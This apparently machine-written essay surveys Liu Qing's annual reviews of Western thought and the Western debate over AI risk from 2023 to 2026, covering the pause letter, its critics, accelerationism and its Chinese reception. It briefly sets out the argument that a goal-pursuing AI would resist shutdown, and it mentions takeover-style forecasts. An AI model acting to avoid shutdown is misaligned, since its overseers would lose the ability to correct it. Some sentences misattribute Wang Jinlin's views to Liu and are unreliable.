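# Liu Qing's annual reviews of Western thought and their coverage of AI debates

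## What the annual review is and how it is written

Liu Qing, a political theorist at East China Normal University in Shanghai, has written the 西方思想年度述评 ("annual review of Western thought") for Chinese readers every year since 2003. He writes it at the end of the year and surveys what Western thinkers have argued about over the previous twelve months. The twentieth edition covered 2022, the year the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, so Liu had an established approach well before AI became a subject of general debate. That approach owes a good deal to his route into political theory.

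### Liu Qing's career and standing

Liu first trained as a chemical engineer. He grew up in Qinghai, in northwestern China, where his parents had moved from Shanghai in the 1950s to build a radio station. In 1978, just after the Cultural Revolution, he entered a textile institute in Shanghai. In the 1980s he switched to teaching social science, wrote poems and experimental plays, and attended the lectures that introduced young Chinese academics to Nietzsche, Weber and Sartre. These details come from an April 2020 magazine profile and interview by the journalist Li Zongtao, which the historian David Ownby translated as *Liu Qing Interview with Southern People Weekly*.

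Liu trained in political theory in the United States. According to East China Normal University, he took a master's degree in political science at Marquette University in Milwaukee in 1994 and a doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 2003. He joined the Shanghai university that same year, chaired its politics department from 2013 to 2020, and has been a distinguished professor since 2019. The first annual review also dates from 2003. By then he already had experience presenting ideas to a Chinese public. He had edited Century China, a website for intellectuals, from 2000, and had been associate editor of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*.

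His books cover the same subjects as the review. *The Undetermined Moment* (2006) is about modernity and Western thought. The subtitle of *The Age of Quarrel* (2013), *Tracing Contemporary Intellectual Debates in the West*, would also describe the review. His translations include a volume on the legacy of Isaiah Berlin, Charles Larmore's *The Morals of Modernity* and, with others, *A Secular Age* by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Liu often refers to Taylor and Berlin when he explains his own work.

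Ownby calls Liu "an important liberal public intellectual". The phrase does not imply that Liu is a dissident, though Western readers may take it that way. Ownby's *Introduction to Xu Jilin* describes Xu, a historian and Liu's friend and colleague, as a liberal who belongs to the establishment and whose arguments people could openly defend in China between roughly 2000 and 2015, and to a large degree still can. Liu, a chaired professor at the same state university, works from much the same position.

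Liu is a liberal who bases his case for liberalism on recent changes in Chinese society, not on a claim that it fits human nature everywhere. His essay *Liberalism in Contemporary China* argues that over the last few decades Chinese people have come to expect equal standing, to think of themselves as individuals and to accept that others live by different ideals. It argues that liberalism meets these expectations better than its rivals, socialism and Confucianism. Liu therefore has a stake in some of the Western debates he reports to China each year.

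He also has an audience outside the universities. He has taught a course on Dedao, an online platform that Ownby likens to TED talks, and has given philosophy lessons to children and their parents in a Shanghai bookshop. According to *十三邀-刘擎*, an anonymous viewer's notes on his appearance on the interview programme 十三邀, he said that everyone now feels some loss of control because distant forces shape their lives without their consent.

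### The review and its neighbours

By the spring of 2020 Liu had been writing the review for seventeen years, and the 2019 edition was long enough to run in three parts. Matthew Galway, who translated Liu's essay on liberalism with Lu Hua, introduces him to English readers as "famous for his annual reviews of Western academic and social-political currents", which suggests that they cover more than philosophy. Neither Galway nor Ownby lists the topics of any edition, so it is unclear from their accounts whether the review covered AI before 2022. Liu does not bring up AI in the long 2020 interview. His closest remark is that technological revolutions and sudden catastrophes can overturn old paradigms, so that yesterday's good solution becomes a new problem.

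Chinese readers want a yearly survey of Western thought partly because of how the Chinese humanities recovered after Mao. Liu Kang (2020), a literary scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Duke University who is not a collaborator of Liu Qing's, argues that China had almost no intellectual exchange with the West between 1949 and 1978. For the next forty years, he writes, Chinese scholars worked mainly by translating Western theory and using it to discuss Chinese problems. Scholars who rely on imported theory benefit from someone who can tell them what has recently come out and which of it matters.

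Two fellow philosophers praise the review in the 2020 profile. Zhou Lian says that it requires very wide reading, a firm grounding in theory and an eye for the "most representative and even forward-looking topics" in a whole year of Western scholarship. Chen Jiaying says more bluntly that the review is well worth reading and that "there is no one else in China who can do this". This praise warrants some caution, because Ownby warns that the profile is "a bit of a puff piece", and it contains no criticism of the review. The profile's most ambiguous compliment comes from Xu Jilin, who thinks that Liu is better as a performer than as a professor or scholar.

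Chen's claim is also too broad, because other Chinese scholars write yearly surveys of foreign thought. *A Study on World Left-Wing Trends and Movements*, by Zhou Miao, Song Lidan and Kang Yanru, covers the foreign left in 2019, the same year as Liu's three-part edition. Lu Shaochen's *英国* ("Britain") surveys British Marxist scholarship around 2018, the bicentenary of Marx's birth, with sections on new biographies of Marx, rereadings of *Capital*, race and uneven development, and state sovereignty.

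Zhou Miao and colleagues present the year's left-wing scholarship as an effort to show the continuing value and vitality of Marxism. They start from a school of thought and take examples of it from the year. Liu starts from the year as a whole and has to decide what in it matters, which is harder and leaves much more to his judgement.

### How Liu chooses

Liu's clearest statement about selection concerns his Dedao course. In the interview Ownby translated, he says he passed over classical texts and chose twentieth-century thinkers with "a direct and obvious impact on public culture". This choice reflects his view that historians of ideas should study the ideas that influence how people ordinarily act and make moral judgements, even people who have never heard the thinker's name, as well as the most profound or refined theories. Such ideas may well be wrong, and Liu considers their flaws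 another reason to study them.

Liu calls this layer of shared belief a "social imaginary", a term he takes from Taylor. His essay lists three ways it differs from a theory. People carry it in images, stories and myths rather than as a set of propositions. Large groups, perhaps whole societies, share it, while a theory usually belongs to a few people. It also gives people a shared sense of what is legitimate, which makes joint practices possible. A theory can become part of a social imaginary, but being true or rigorous is not enough unless it also helps people make sense of their own situation.

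Liu gives the example of time, which people have thought of as a cycle and as a line. He sees no philosophical ground for ranking one view above the other. The linear view prevailed in the modern period because it suited the way modern societies live.

It is reasonable to read the annual review this way, but this is an inference, and the two tasks differ somewhat. A lecturer looking back over the twentieth century can see which ideas took hold, but a reviewer in December who applies the test of public influence to that year has to guess which arguments will last. Zhou Lian concedes this by using the word "forward-looking". On Taylor's account, a theory spreads first among elites and only later through society, and Liu's own history of Chinese liberalism shows how slow this can be. Yan Fu and Hu Shi were arguing for liberal ideas in the first half of the twentieth century, but by Liu's reckoning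 those ideas entered the social imaginary only in the last twenty-odd years.

Liu also explains why a Chinese reader should care what has influence in the West. He argues that after a century of Marxism, liberalism, Western science and Western films, nobody can draw a clean line between what is Chinese and what came from outside. He rejects the familiar comparison of foreign ideas to plants that either take to Chinese soil or die, because plants also change the soil. In the interview he makes the point with Plato's cave. Someone who climbs out may find another cave instead of the sun, but on seeing it he realises for the first time that he had been living in one. Liu's everyday example is the beating of children, which his generation took for granted until they saw a society where parents did not beat their children and order did not collapse.

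### How he handles a dispute

Liu still remembers a distinction that James Rhodes, his adviser at Marquette, drew between lawyers and Socratic arguers. A lawyer argues to win, collecting whatever helps the case and avoiding, distorting or suppressing whatever helps the other side, while a Socratic arguer examines all the evidence to find out what is true. Liu says a Socratic arguer still defends a position but listens to the opponent, who may improve it. In the same interview, he complains that Chinese academic debate suffers because nobody, from parents to scholars, has the habit of admitting mistakes.

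Many academics say this sort of thing, but Liu's response to a student's paper in 2007 suggests that he means it. The student, Ma Hualing, had defended Isaiah Berlin against criticisms by the philosopher Leo Strauss and the Chinese scholar Liu Xiaofeng. Liu Qing likens himself to Berlin and had already published his translation of the book on Berlin's legacy, so the paper defended his side. He still covered it in red ink, called it "empty and specious", and told Ma to define where the question came from, go through the literature, and only then argue.

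The 2020 interview gives a small example of how Liu handles a Western book, the American historian Stephanie Coontz's history of marriage. He begins with the idea that love should be the foundation of marriage, which he points out was radically new in Europe and North America two hundred years ago. Some critics at the time warned that love was too unstable to support an institution. Love marriage survived despite their warning, but Liu thinks this was because older, unromantic supports stayed in place. He thinks the social changes Coontz describes are now removing those supports, so the critics may yet prove right. He then adds his own suspicion that modern values in general have depended on traditions they are wearing away, and applies it to democracies that rest on the will of voters.

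Liu (2015), *“中学西渐”视野下的中国思想变革*, is a four-page review of *Changing Referents* by the political theorist Leigh Jenco. Jenco treats the debates of modern Chinese thinkers as a model of how to learn from others, and proposes that Western theory could use that model to stop putting the West at the centre. Liu reports this thesis and then again moves from one book to a wider trend, in which Western scholars look to Chinese thought and practice for theory that applies generally.

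Neither piece is an edition of the review, but both show what a reader can expect from Liu. He states the other side fairly, then quite quickly gives his own diagnosis. The diagnosis calls for some alertness because it tends to reflect his long-standing worries about modernity.

### Four terms from the AI debate

A large language model is an AI system that its developers train to predict text; ChatGPT runs on one. AI risk means possible harm from AI, ranging from disinformation today to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was referring to the extreme end of this range when he said, on leaving Google in 2023, that AI might threaten humanity more urgently than climate change, as the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2023) reported. AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and institutions that direct or limit how people build and use AI. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua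 University told the same newspaper that governance is persistently difficult because regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and once it exists they often find that action comes too late or costs too much.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value, which raises the question of which people. The Chinese philosophy paper *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* discusses alignment and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The writer posed as an unmarried woman with a good income and asked DeepSeek whether to marry soon, as her parents wished. It advised her to put herself first. The writer saw this advice as Western liberalism, at odds with Confucian family values, and attributed it to the Chinese internet text the model was trained on.

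## How the review reported ChatGPT, the call for a pause and AI risk

The texts of the 2022 to 2025 editions were not available, and Ownby follows the review only as far as the 2019 edition. This section therefore describes the Western debate of those years, any part of which Liu may have left out. He was well placed to follow it. The Harvard-Yenching Institute's *Liu Qing* lists him as a visiting scholar there from August 2023 to May 2024, which includes the months when he would normally have written the 2023 edition.

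After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, some universities immediately banned students from using it for essays, and newspaper columnists announced the end of education, according to the philosopher Yuk Hui's *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023). Competitors quickly released their own chatbots. GZERO Media's *2023* (2023), a review of the year in AI, lists Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude among them, and dates OpenAI's upgrade of ChatGPT to the more capable GPT-4 to March 2023.

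### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to pause.

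The signatories did not ask for a halt to all AI research, and they wanted work to continue on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. During the six-month pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. Governments were to set up regulators for AI, track large concentrations of computing power, require ways of telling real from synthetic media, and settle who is liable when AI causes harm.

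The signatories' main reason for seeking a pause was that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood the news with propaganda. They added that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

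The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The early list also contained false signatures, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the letter.

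Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for Time magazine, he argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people if it is much more intelligent than they are. Researchers normally learn from failure, but a failure with such a system could kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. He concluded that governments should ban all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and enforce the ban by tracking specialised chips and, if necessary, destroying a rogue data centre from the air.

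Yudkowsky's proposal is alarming, but it addresses enforcement, which the letter leaves mostly to goodwill and unspecified government action. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who opposed the pause, saw no realistic way to stop every team from scaling up its models without government intervention, which he thought would set a terrible precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not then training GPT-5, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. No leading laboratory announced the pause the signatories had asked for.

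### The reply from the critics of present harms

The sharpest reply came from people whose work the letter cited. The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) for the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. In that paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that language models string words together based on how those words tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They also warned about the models' environmental cost, the biases in their training data and readers' tendency to see a mind behind fluent text. They did not claim that the models' intelligence rivaled that of humans.

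The four answered on 31 March 2023. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including the labelling of synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter addressed none of the harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

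The critics overstated one point. The letter does mention propaganda and lost jobs, and its proposals on liability and auditing would apply to ordinary products as well as future superhuman ones. But they were right that it omits the people who label training data and those whose writing and pictures the companies took. It also describes the danger as coming from "digital minds", whereas the critics hold companies responsible.

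The two sides could have supported many of the same laws, but they disagreed about what a regulator with limited time should address first. The answer depends partly on how likely the distant dangers are. Someone who sees a serious chance of human extinction within twenty years will not accept that it can wait until the labour disputes are settled, while those who consider the chance negligible will think that discussing it helps the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are.

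The geographer Federico Cugurullo takes the critics' argument about power further. In *人工智能的隐晦政治* ("The obscure politics of artificial intelligence"), which appeared in Chinese translation in 2026, he calls uncontrollable AI a myth. He argues that a small number of powerful actors control AI through undemocratic decisions, and he wants citizens to be able to steer its development or prevent it from the start. The pause letter's signatories also objected to leaving the decision to unelected executives, but their proposed remedies relied on experts and regulators and gave the public no direct part. Cugurullo's argument is stronger on who should decide than on safety, because a developer who controls a company may still fail to control what its AI system does.

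### Whether ChatGPT understands anything

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay of March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that a language model, which extracts patterns from text, can describe and predict but not explain. Anyone who has watched apples fall can predict that the next one will fall too. An explanation refers to gravity, and so covers what would happen in unseen cases and what could not happen at all. They also drew the moral conclusion that a system unable to tell the possible from the impossible will either endorse good and bad decisions alike or refuse to commit itself to any. The argument reached China quickly, and Wang Jinlin (2023), in *诸神之战* ("War of the gods"), set it beside the more hopeful view of Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, who saw the start of an intellectual revolution.

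Chomsky and his colleagues suggested that a model might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people. GPT-4 and its successors read the sentence correctly and can explain its grammar.

Chomsky and his colleagues also claimed that such programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones, which would make the programs useless as evidence about the human mind. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text into artificial languages that no human community could plausibly speak. Some had shuffled words, and others had grammatical rules that depended on counting word positions. They then trained small models of the GPT-2 type on each. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible languages. This counts against the claim as stated, though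 it does not show that the models learn language as children do.

Bender's objection is harder to test. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which she wrote with Alexander Koller, describes two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has nothing to connect the words to, because it has never seen a bear or a stick. On this view, more text could not teach it what the words refer to.

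The usual answer is that predicting text well may require a model to represent what the text is about. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, gives a small example. They trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could tell from the model's internal activity which squares each player held. When they changed that activity to match a different position, the model's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly. A board game is much simpler than the world, and Bender could reply that a model can track a board without knowing what a game is. But the result makes it hard to maintain that a model trained only on sequences can hold nothing except statistics about which symbol follows which.

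Hui puts the limit elsewhere, saying that ChatGPT seems to have mastered syntax and semantics but not yet content. Whether AI understands language does not settle how dangerous it is, though both camps sometimes argued as if it did. A system could write convincing propaganda or find a flaw in a bank's software without understanding anything in Bender's sense. Understanding matters more to whether people should trust a system, since someone who relies on a chatbot's medical advice usually assumes that it understands what an illness is.

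### Those who thought the alarm unfounded

LeCun doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. In June 2023 he compared the demand to make superintelligent AI safe with asking an engineer in 1930 to make a turbojet safe, which nobody could do before somebody had designed one. The comparison is good while superintelligent AI is far off, but it weakens as the technology gets closer. Engineers could also test a jet engine on the ground and survive its failure, whereas Yudkowsky denies that people could do this with a superhuman system.

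In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that AI is code that people write and own, with no evolved drive to survive, so the fear that it will decide to kill us is a category error. But the more careful version of that fear does not depend on a survival instinct. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal afterwards. Andreessen also suspected the motives of some who asked for regulation, because large companies gain when new rules keep smaller competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable, but the danger could be real whatever their motives.

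Accelerationism, the view that technical progress should be sped up, is older than the pause letter. Its best-known form, "effective accelerationism", dates from 2022 and was named to mock effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI safety. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* attributes its popularity to concerns beyond AI. Many of the technologists who took it up did not work on AI but feared that public suspicion of the technology industry had become entrenched enough to stop progress altogether. They argued that people learn what a technology does by using it, so excessive caution keeps them ignorant of the risks they worry about. This argument works well for faults that users can notice and repair, but badly for a disaster that cannot be undone.

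Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sought a middle position between the camps in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines and secure software, while remaining wary of those that concentrate power. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, welcomed this as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension, which no single slogan such as "slow down" or "go faster" could capture. Sorting technologies this way is difficult because the same model can help a programmer to repair a flaw and an attacker to find it.

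### How soon, and what governments did

The pause letter gave no date for the dangers it described. Hinton gave a rough indication when he left Google in May 2023, saying he had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did. Later that month he, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement did not call for a pause, which is probably why the heads of the laboratories could sign it.

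Forecasts had moved further apart by 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up, leading to superhuman AI within a few years. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to this way of thinking in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, firms and courts take a long time to reorganise around a new tool, however quickly it improves. Much of their disagreement concerned whether an AI system could do serious damage before institutions had adopted it.

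Governments chose regulation over a pause. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It sets strict requirements for uses it classes as high-risk and additional requirements for the most capable general models.

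International agreements were broader but required less. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most advanced models. It committed them to cooperate on identifying risks but contained no limits on training and no means of enforcement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

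In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further than its 2023 letter and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The 2023 letter had objected to decisions by unelected executives but had not asked for the public's consent.

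## What Chinese readers could learn, and Liu Qing's own view of AI

Chinese readers could follow the Western debate over ChatGPT well before Liu's 2023 review appeared. Henry Kissinger and two co-authors published their essay on the coming "intellectual revolution" in late February 2023. The Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu (2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The arrival of post-human civilisation and the ultimate question of ChatGPT"), cites a Chinese version that Tencent's website carried on 28 February. Liu's end-of-year review could offer these readers little news, but it could organise the arguments, show who was answering whom and judge which arguments had lasted. Two Chinese accounts from May 2023 give some idea of what readers already had, and so of how much they needed such a review.

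### A Chinese signatory explains himself

On 12 May 2023, the technology page of Wenhui Daily, a general newspaper, carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who had signed the pause letter. Zeng directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and belongs to a UNESCO expert group on the same subject. He said that generative AI was moving so fast that a potential risk could become real within weeks. He also said that companies were all building large models while few people discussed how to prevent harm. Zeng did not think six months would be long enough to work the risks out, but he defended the pause as a trial period that would be better than no preparation at all.

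Zeng partly agreed with both camps in the Western dispute. Like Hinton, he thought AI might be a more pressing challenge than climate change, but he also held, much as Bender does, that current systems only look intelligent. A chatbot that responds to "I'm unhappy" by asking how it can cheer the user up seems to understand the feeling, but Zeng said it has only linked one piece of text to another. It has no concept of "I", so it cannot tell itself from others or put itself in their place. Bender and her co-authors attacked the letter, whereas Zeng was alarmed by this lack of understanding because people in many fields were already trying to hand human responsibilities to a tool that cannot bear them.

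Liu also wanted cities to keep places where nobody needs to use AI. He told anxious parents that a child with time to spare would do better to study psychology or philosophy than to start on AI early.

Shen Qiusha, who interviewed Zeng, wrote a longer report for the same page. She pointed out that Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Bengio and LeCun, had said nothing about the letter while he was at Google. After he left, he called the risk serious and fairly close but thought it naive to believe anyone could stop AI development.

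Shen made an important mistake about what the letter's signatories feared. She listed the letter's questions, including the one about nonhuman minds that might replace people, but then told readers that the signatories weren't worried about AI soon surpassing human intelligence, only about it making human life meaningless and breaking up social relations. They were worried about AI surpassing human intelligence too, so a reader who trusted her summary would have underestimated their fear of losing control.

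Her report was stronger on regulation. China's internet regulator had issued draft rules for generative AI on 11 April, and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University explained that they required reliable sources of training data, notice to users that content came from AI, and liability when it caused harm. Liang was fairly relaxed about the future. He pointed out that carmakers fitted brakes before they sold cars in large numbers and were still adding airbags a century later. Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI thought the technology would be less frightening if people could reliably recognise what it produced, though he had a commercial interest in this view because his company develops tools for doing that.

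### What the philosophers offered

Academic readers could turn to a journal that ran a "roundtable" on ChatGPT in its fifth issue of 2023, with essays by Wang Xingfu and his Fudan colleague Wang Jinlin. Wang Jinlin gave the Western dispute a single paragraph, which covered Kissinger's hopes, Chomsky's scorn, and the view of LeCun and others that chatbots do not know human norms of honesty and decency and are at most "very interesting tools". He then turned to his own thesis, that anyone who regards ChatGPT only as a tool has missed what is happening.

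Liu starts from the claim that knowledge and language make people what they are. Machines have begun to produce both, in a way people do not, so he expects human nature itself to change. He asks whether machine-made phrases might pollute human language as edited genes might pollute the gene pool. He thinks a language model could change people without their noticing, whereas a nuclear weapon, though frightening, remains an instrument. He therefore considers a pause too shallow a response. It might teach people something about how these systems appear, but it could not reverse what was coming.

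Part of this rests on weak evidence. Wang Jinlin asked ChatGPT how it works and used its five-step answer as evidence that generating knowledge is its core function. A chatbot produces a description of itself in the same way as any other text, so the answer is a poor guide to how ChatGPT works. He also asserts that the model fully understands what people ask of it. Chomsky and Bender deny this, and he does not argue against them.

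Wang Xingfu is more useful on what people could do. He borrows the critic Walter Benjamin's image of a burning fuse that someone must cut before the spark reaches the dynamite. Disasters come unannounced, so people who wait for certainty may act too late. He also draws on Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, who thinks the people who live with a technology should help shape it by debating it publicly, taking part in its design and reinventing it as they use it. Wang calls Benjamin and Feenberg two extremes, one concerned with a final decision and the other with everyday politics, and thinks the choice between them depends on how one judges the facts. Yudkowsky and Cugurullo differ in much the same way, though Wang's essay mentions neither. Feenberg's proposal also gives ordinary people a direct role, which the pause letter did not.

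Chinese readers could find a sceptical view in Xu Yingjin's (2023) *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* ("'The they', 'bad faith' and chat software"). Xu, also at Fudan, saw no real scientific innovation in ChatGPT, which he described as older chatbot technology combined with deep learning and trained on enormous amounts of text. He feared it would mechanically copy average opinion on a vast scale.

Neither Shen nor the two roundtable contributors reported the reply by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors to the pause letter. Shen mentioned that many technical people saw ChatGPT as a "high-tech parrot", so a version of the critics' metaphor reached Chinese readers without their complaints about the companies. An end-of-year survey could have added the most by covering this criticism.

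### Fair picture or steering

The same omission can help test whether Liu's annual review gave readers a fair picture of a foreign dispute or steered them through his choice of topics and sources. If the 2023 edition covers the pause letter but leaves out Bender and her co-authors, it reduces the dispute to one between scientists who are alarmed and scientists who are not. If it reports the views of Bender and her co-authors in their own terms, that is strong evidence that the review is fair.

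Liu's habits support the fair reading. He admires people who look at all the evidence, and he was hard on a student who defended Liu's own side badly. The review format probably helps too, because a writer surveying a year's thought has less reason than Wang Jinlin to treat other people's views hastily.

One reason to think the reviews steer readers is that a survey of Western thought excludes non-Western thinkers by design. Zeng Yi has no obvious place in it, and a reader who relied on the review alone might suppose that Chinese scientists had only watched the dispute over the pause. If Liu applied the test of public influence that he used for his Dedao course, he would also have favoured people who were already famous, such as Musk or Harari, over a specialist in data labelling. His convictions may also influence what he selects. According to the translators' introduction to *Liberalism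 in Contemporary China*, he thinks liberalism has yet to answer people's spiritual needs and must open itself to other traditions. Someone who believes this is likely to find the effect of AI on the meaning of life more interesting than the auditing of models.

Both readings could be true, since a writer can state every argument fairly and still choose which arguments his readers see. That choice has the most influence on people who read nothing else on the subject. Others had plenty of other sources, and in March 2025 they could even hear Harari in person. Peking University's *Boom or doom* (2025) describes the discussion, in which he warned of a reckoning over AI.

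There are no known reader responses to the AI coverage, and no known reprints or published criticism of it, though a fuller search might find some. Zhou Lian and Chen Jiaying praised the review in 2020, but that was before ChatGPT existed, so their praise does not apply to the AI coverage.

### Liu on Harari's *Nexus*

Liu spoke about AI in his own name in September 2024, when he and Xu Jilin discussed Harari's new book *Nexus*. Modern Express (2024) reported the conversation in *我们重新来到奥本海默时刻* ("We are back at the Oppenheimer moment"). Liu regarded *Nexus* as the true third volume of the series that began with *Sapiens*. He thought *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, officially the third volume, was closer to a journalist's answers to pressing problems. *Sapiens* explained history through the stories people share, and *Nexus* explains it through the networks that carry information.

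Harari predicts that a "silicon curtain" will divide the world into two digital empires. People on each side would use different chips, phones and software, and in time would hold different values and even different ideas of who they are. Liu called this the deepest insight in the book. In the explanation quoted after this praise, he said that a computer has no feelings but has learned from masses of data that hatred and incitement hold people's attention, so it decides to show them more of both, which speeds up polarisation. But that process divides people who use the same phones and software. It could make a split between empires worse, but it does not explain why there would be two, which has more to do with trade policy and state control of networks.

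The idea of a silicon curtain probably appealed to Liu because he has spent two decades carrying arguments across such a divide. Harari also compares the screen to the wall of Plato's cave. Liu used the same image in 2020, when he said that people may learn they live in a cave only by seeing another one. A silicon curtain would prevent this by hiding the other cave. Liu did not make this connection in the reported conversation, but it follows from what he had said before.

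His other main topic was robot companions. He thought that modern people had grown disillusioned with love and that a machine could meet some of their emotional needs as an inferior substitute. He did not think it could replace love, because praise or tenderness is worth having only from someone free to withhold it. Liu took this argument from Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the slave's recognition is complete but worthless because the master can never know whether it is sincere.

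Better models do not weaken Liu's argument, because it does not rest on how well the machine talks. But it requires that the machine lack free will, which Liu seems to have taken for granted. It also gives no reason to expect that people will reject the substitute. Xu Jilin drew on the same passage of Hegel to raise a worry missing from Liu's argument, that an owner who can no longer do without a companion that always flatters him has come under its control.

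Xu also introduced the contrast between two rival positions on technology, accelerationism and what he called alignmentism (对齐主义). He put Harari firmly on the second side, as someone who wants technical development to align with human civilisation. Engineers use "alignment" much more narrowly. A laboratory that trains a model to follow its users' intentions is doing alignment work in the technical sense, and it may also be racing its competitors. Xu's contrast works as a description of attitudes, but it does not sort companies or research programmes very well.

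In the report of the conversation, a subheading saying that slowing AI research would be good for humanity appears directly above a passage about Xu, but the opinion is Harari's. He argued that people would benefit if regulation slowed research, because they live by the rhythms of day and season, while algorithms run constantly and keep them permanently online. As a first step, he wanted developers to continue their research but stop releasing revolutionary tools to the public so quickly. Liu and Xu agreed only that the book is a useful warning and that the threat may be more serious than people imagine.

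In remarks from September 2024, Liu expressed worry about AI, mainly about what it does to relations between people, and did not propose a pause. He may have changed his mind since.

### Accelerationism in Chinese by 2026

Chinese readers could study accelerationism well before it became a position on AI. In 2018 the Shanghai news site The Paper published a translation of the left-wing manifesto by Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, who wanted to free technology from capitalism and use it to change society. Ji Weidong's *加速主義* ("Accelerationism", 2026) cites that translation and is the fullest Chinese account of the subject considered here. Ji, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, first presented his argument at a forum on AI regulation and legal philosophy at the University of Hong Kong on 9 October 2025. *Twenty-First Century*, where Liu was once an associate editor, printed it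 in June 2026 with talks by two other participants, Sun Xiaoxia and Sun Haochen. The editors hoped the three talks would help lawmakers in China and elsewhere to think about innovation, risk and human values together.

Ji divides people who think machines could match or surpass humans into those who want strict rules for AI research and those who want to speed it up. He thinks the first group has been well covered but legal theorists have neglected the second. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land proposed pushing the existing social order to its limits until it dissolved. Later he took up the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer and blogger who proposed that a chief executive run the state like a company. Citizens of such a state would have little voice in decisions, but they could leave, and Land treated the freedom to leave as the only universal human right.

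Land moved to Shanghai after leaving the University of Warwick in 1998. Ji thinks Land saw the city's skyscrapers and smart-city projects as a way out of Western modernity, and notes that both Land and Yarvin admired Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. So a theory that reached Chinese readers as a Western import came partly from a Western interpretation of Asian cities, an example of the two-way exchange Liu describes.

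The effective accelerationists wanted to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible, and some claimed that the laws of thermodynamics supported their position. Ji sees their influence in the House of Representatives' vote in May 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, in the White House's AI Action Plan that July and in its March 2026 framework for AI legislation. In his subtitle, he asks whether this amounts to a "Washington Consensus 2.0", a reference to the free-market policies that American institutions once urged on poorer countries.

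In 2024, Xu Jilin used "accelerationism" to name one side of an argument about speed. Ji now uses it to mean a theory of government, and sees the main danger as a few technology companies merging with the state.

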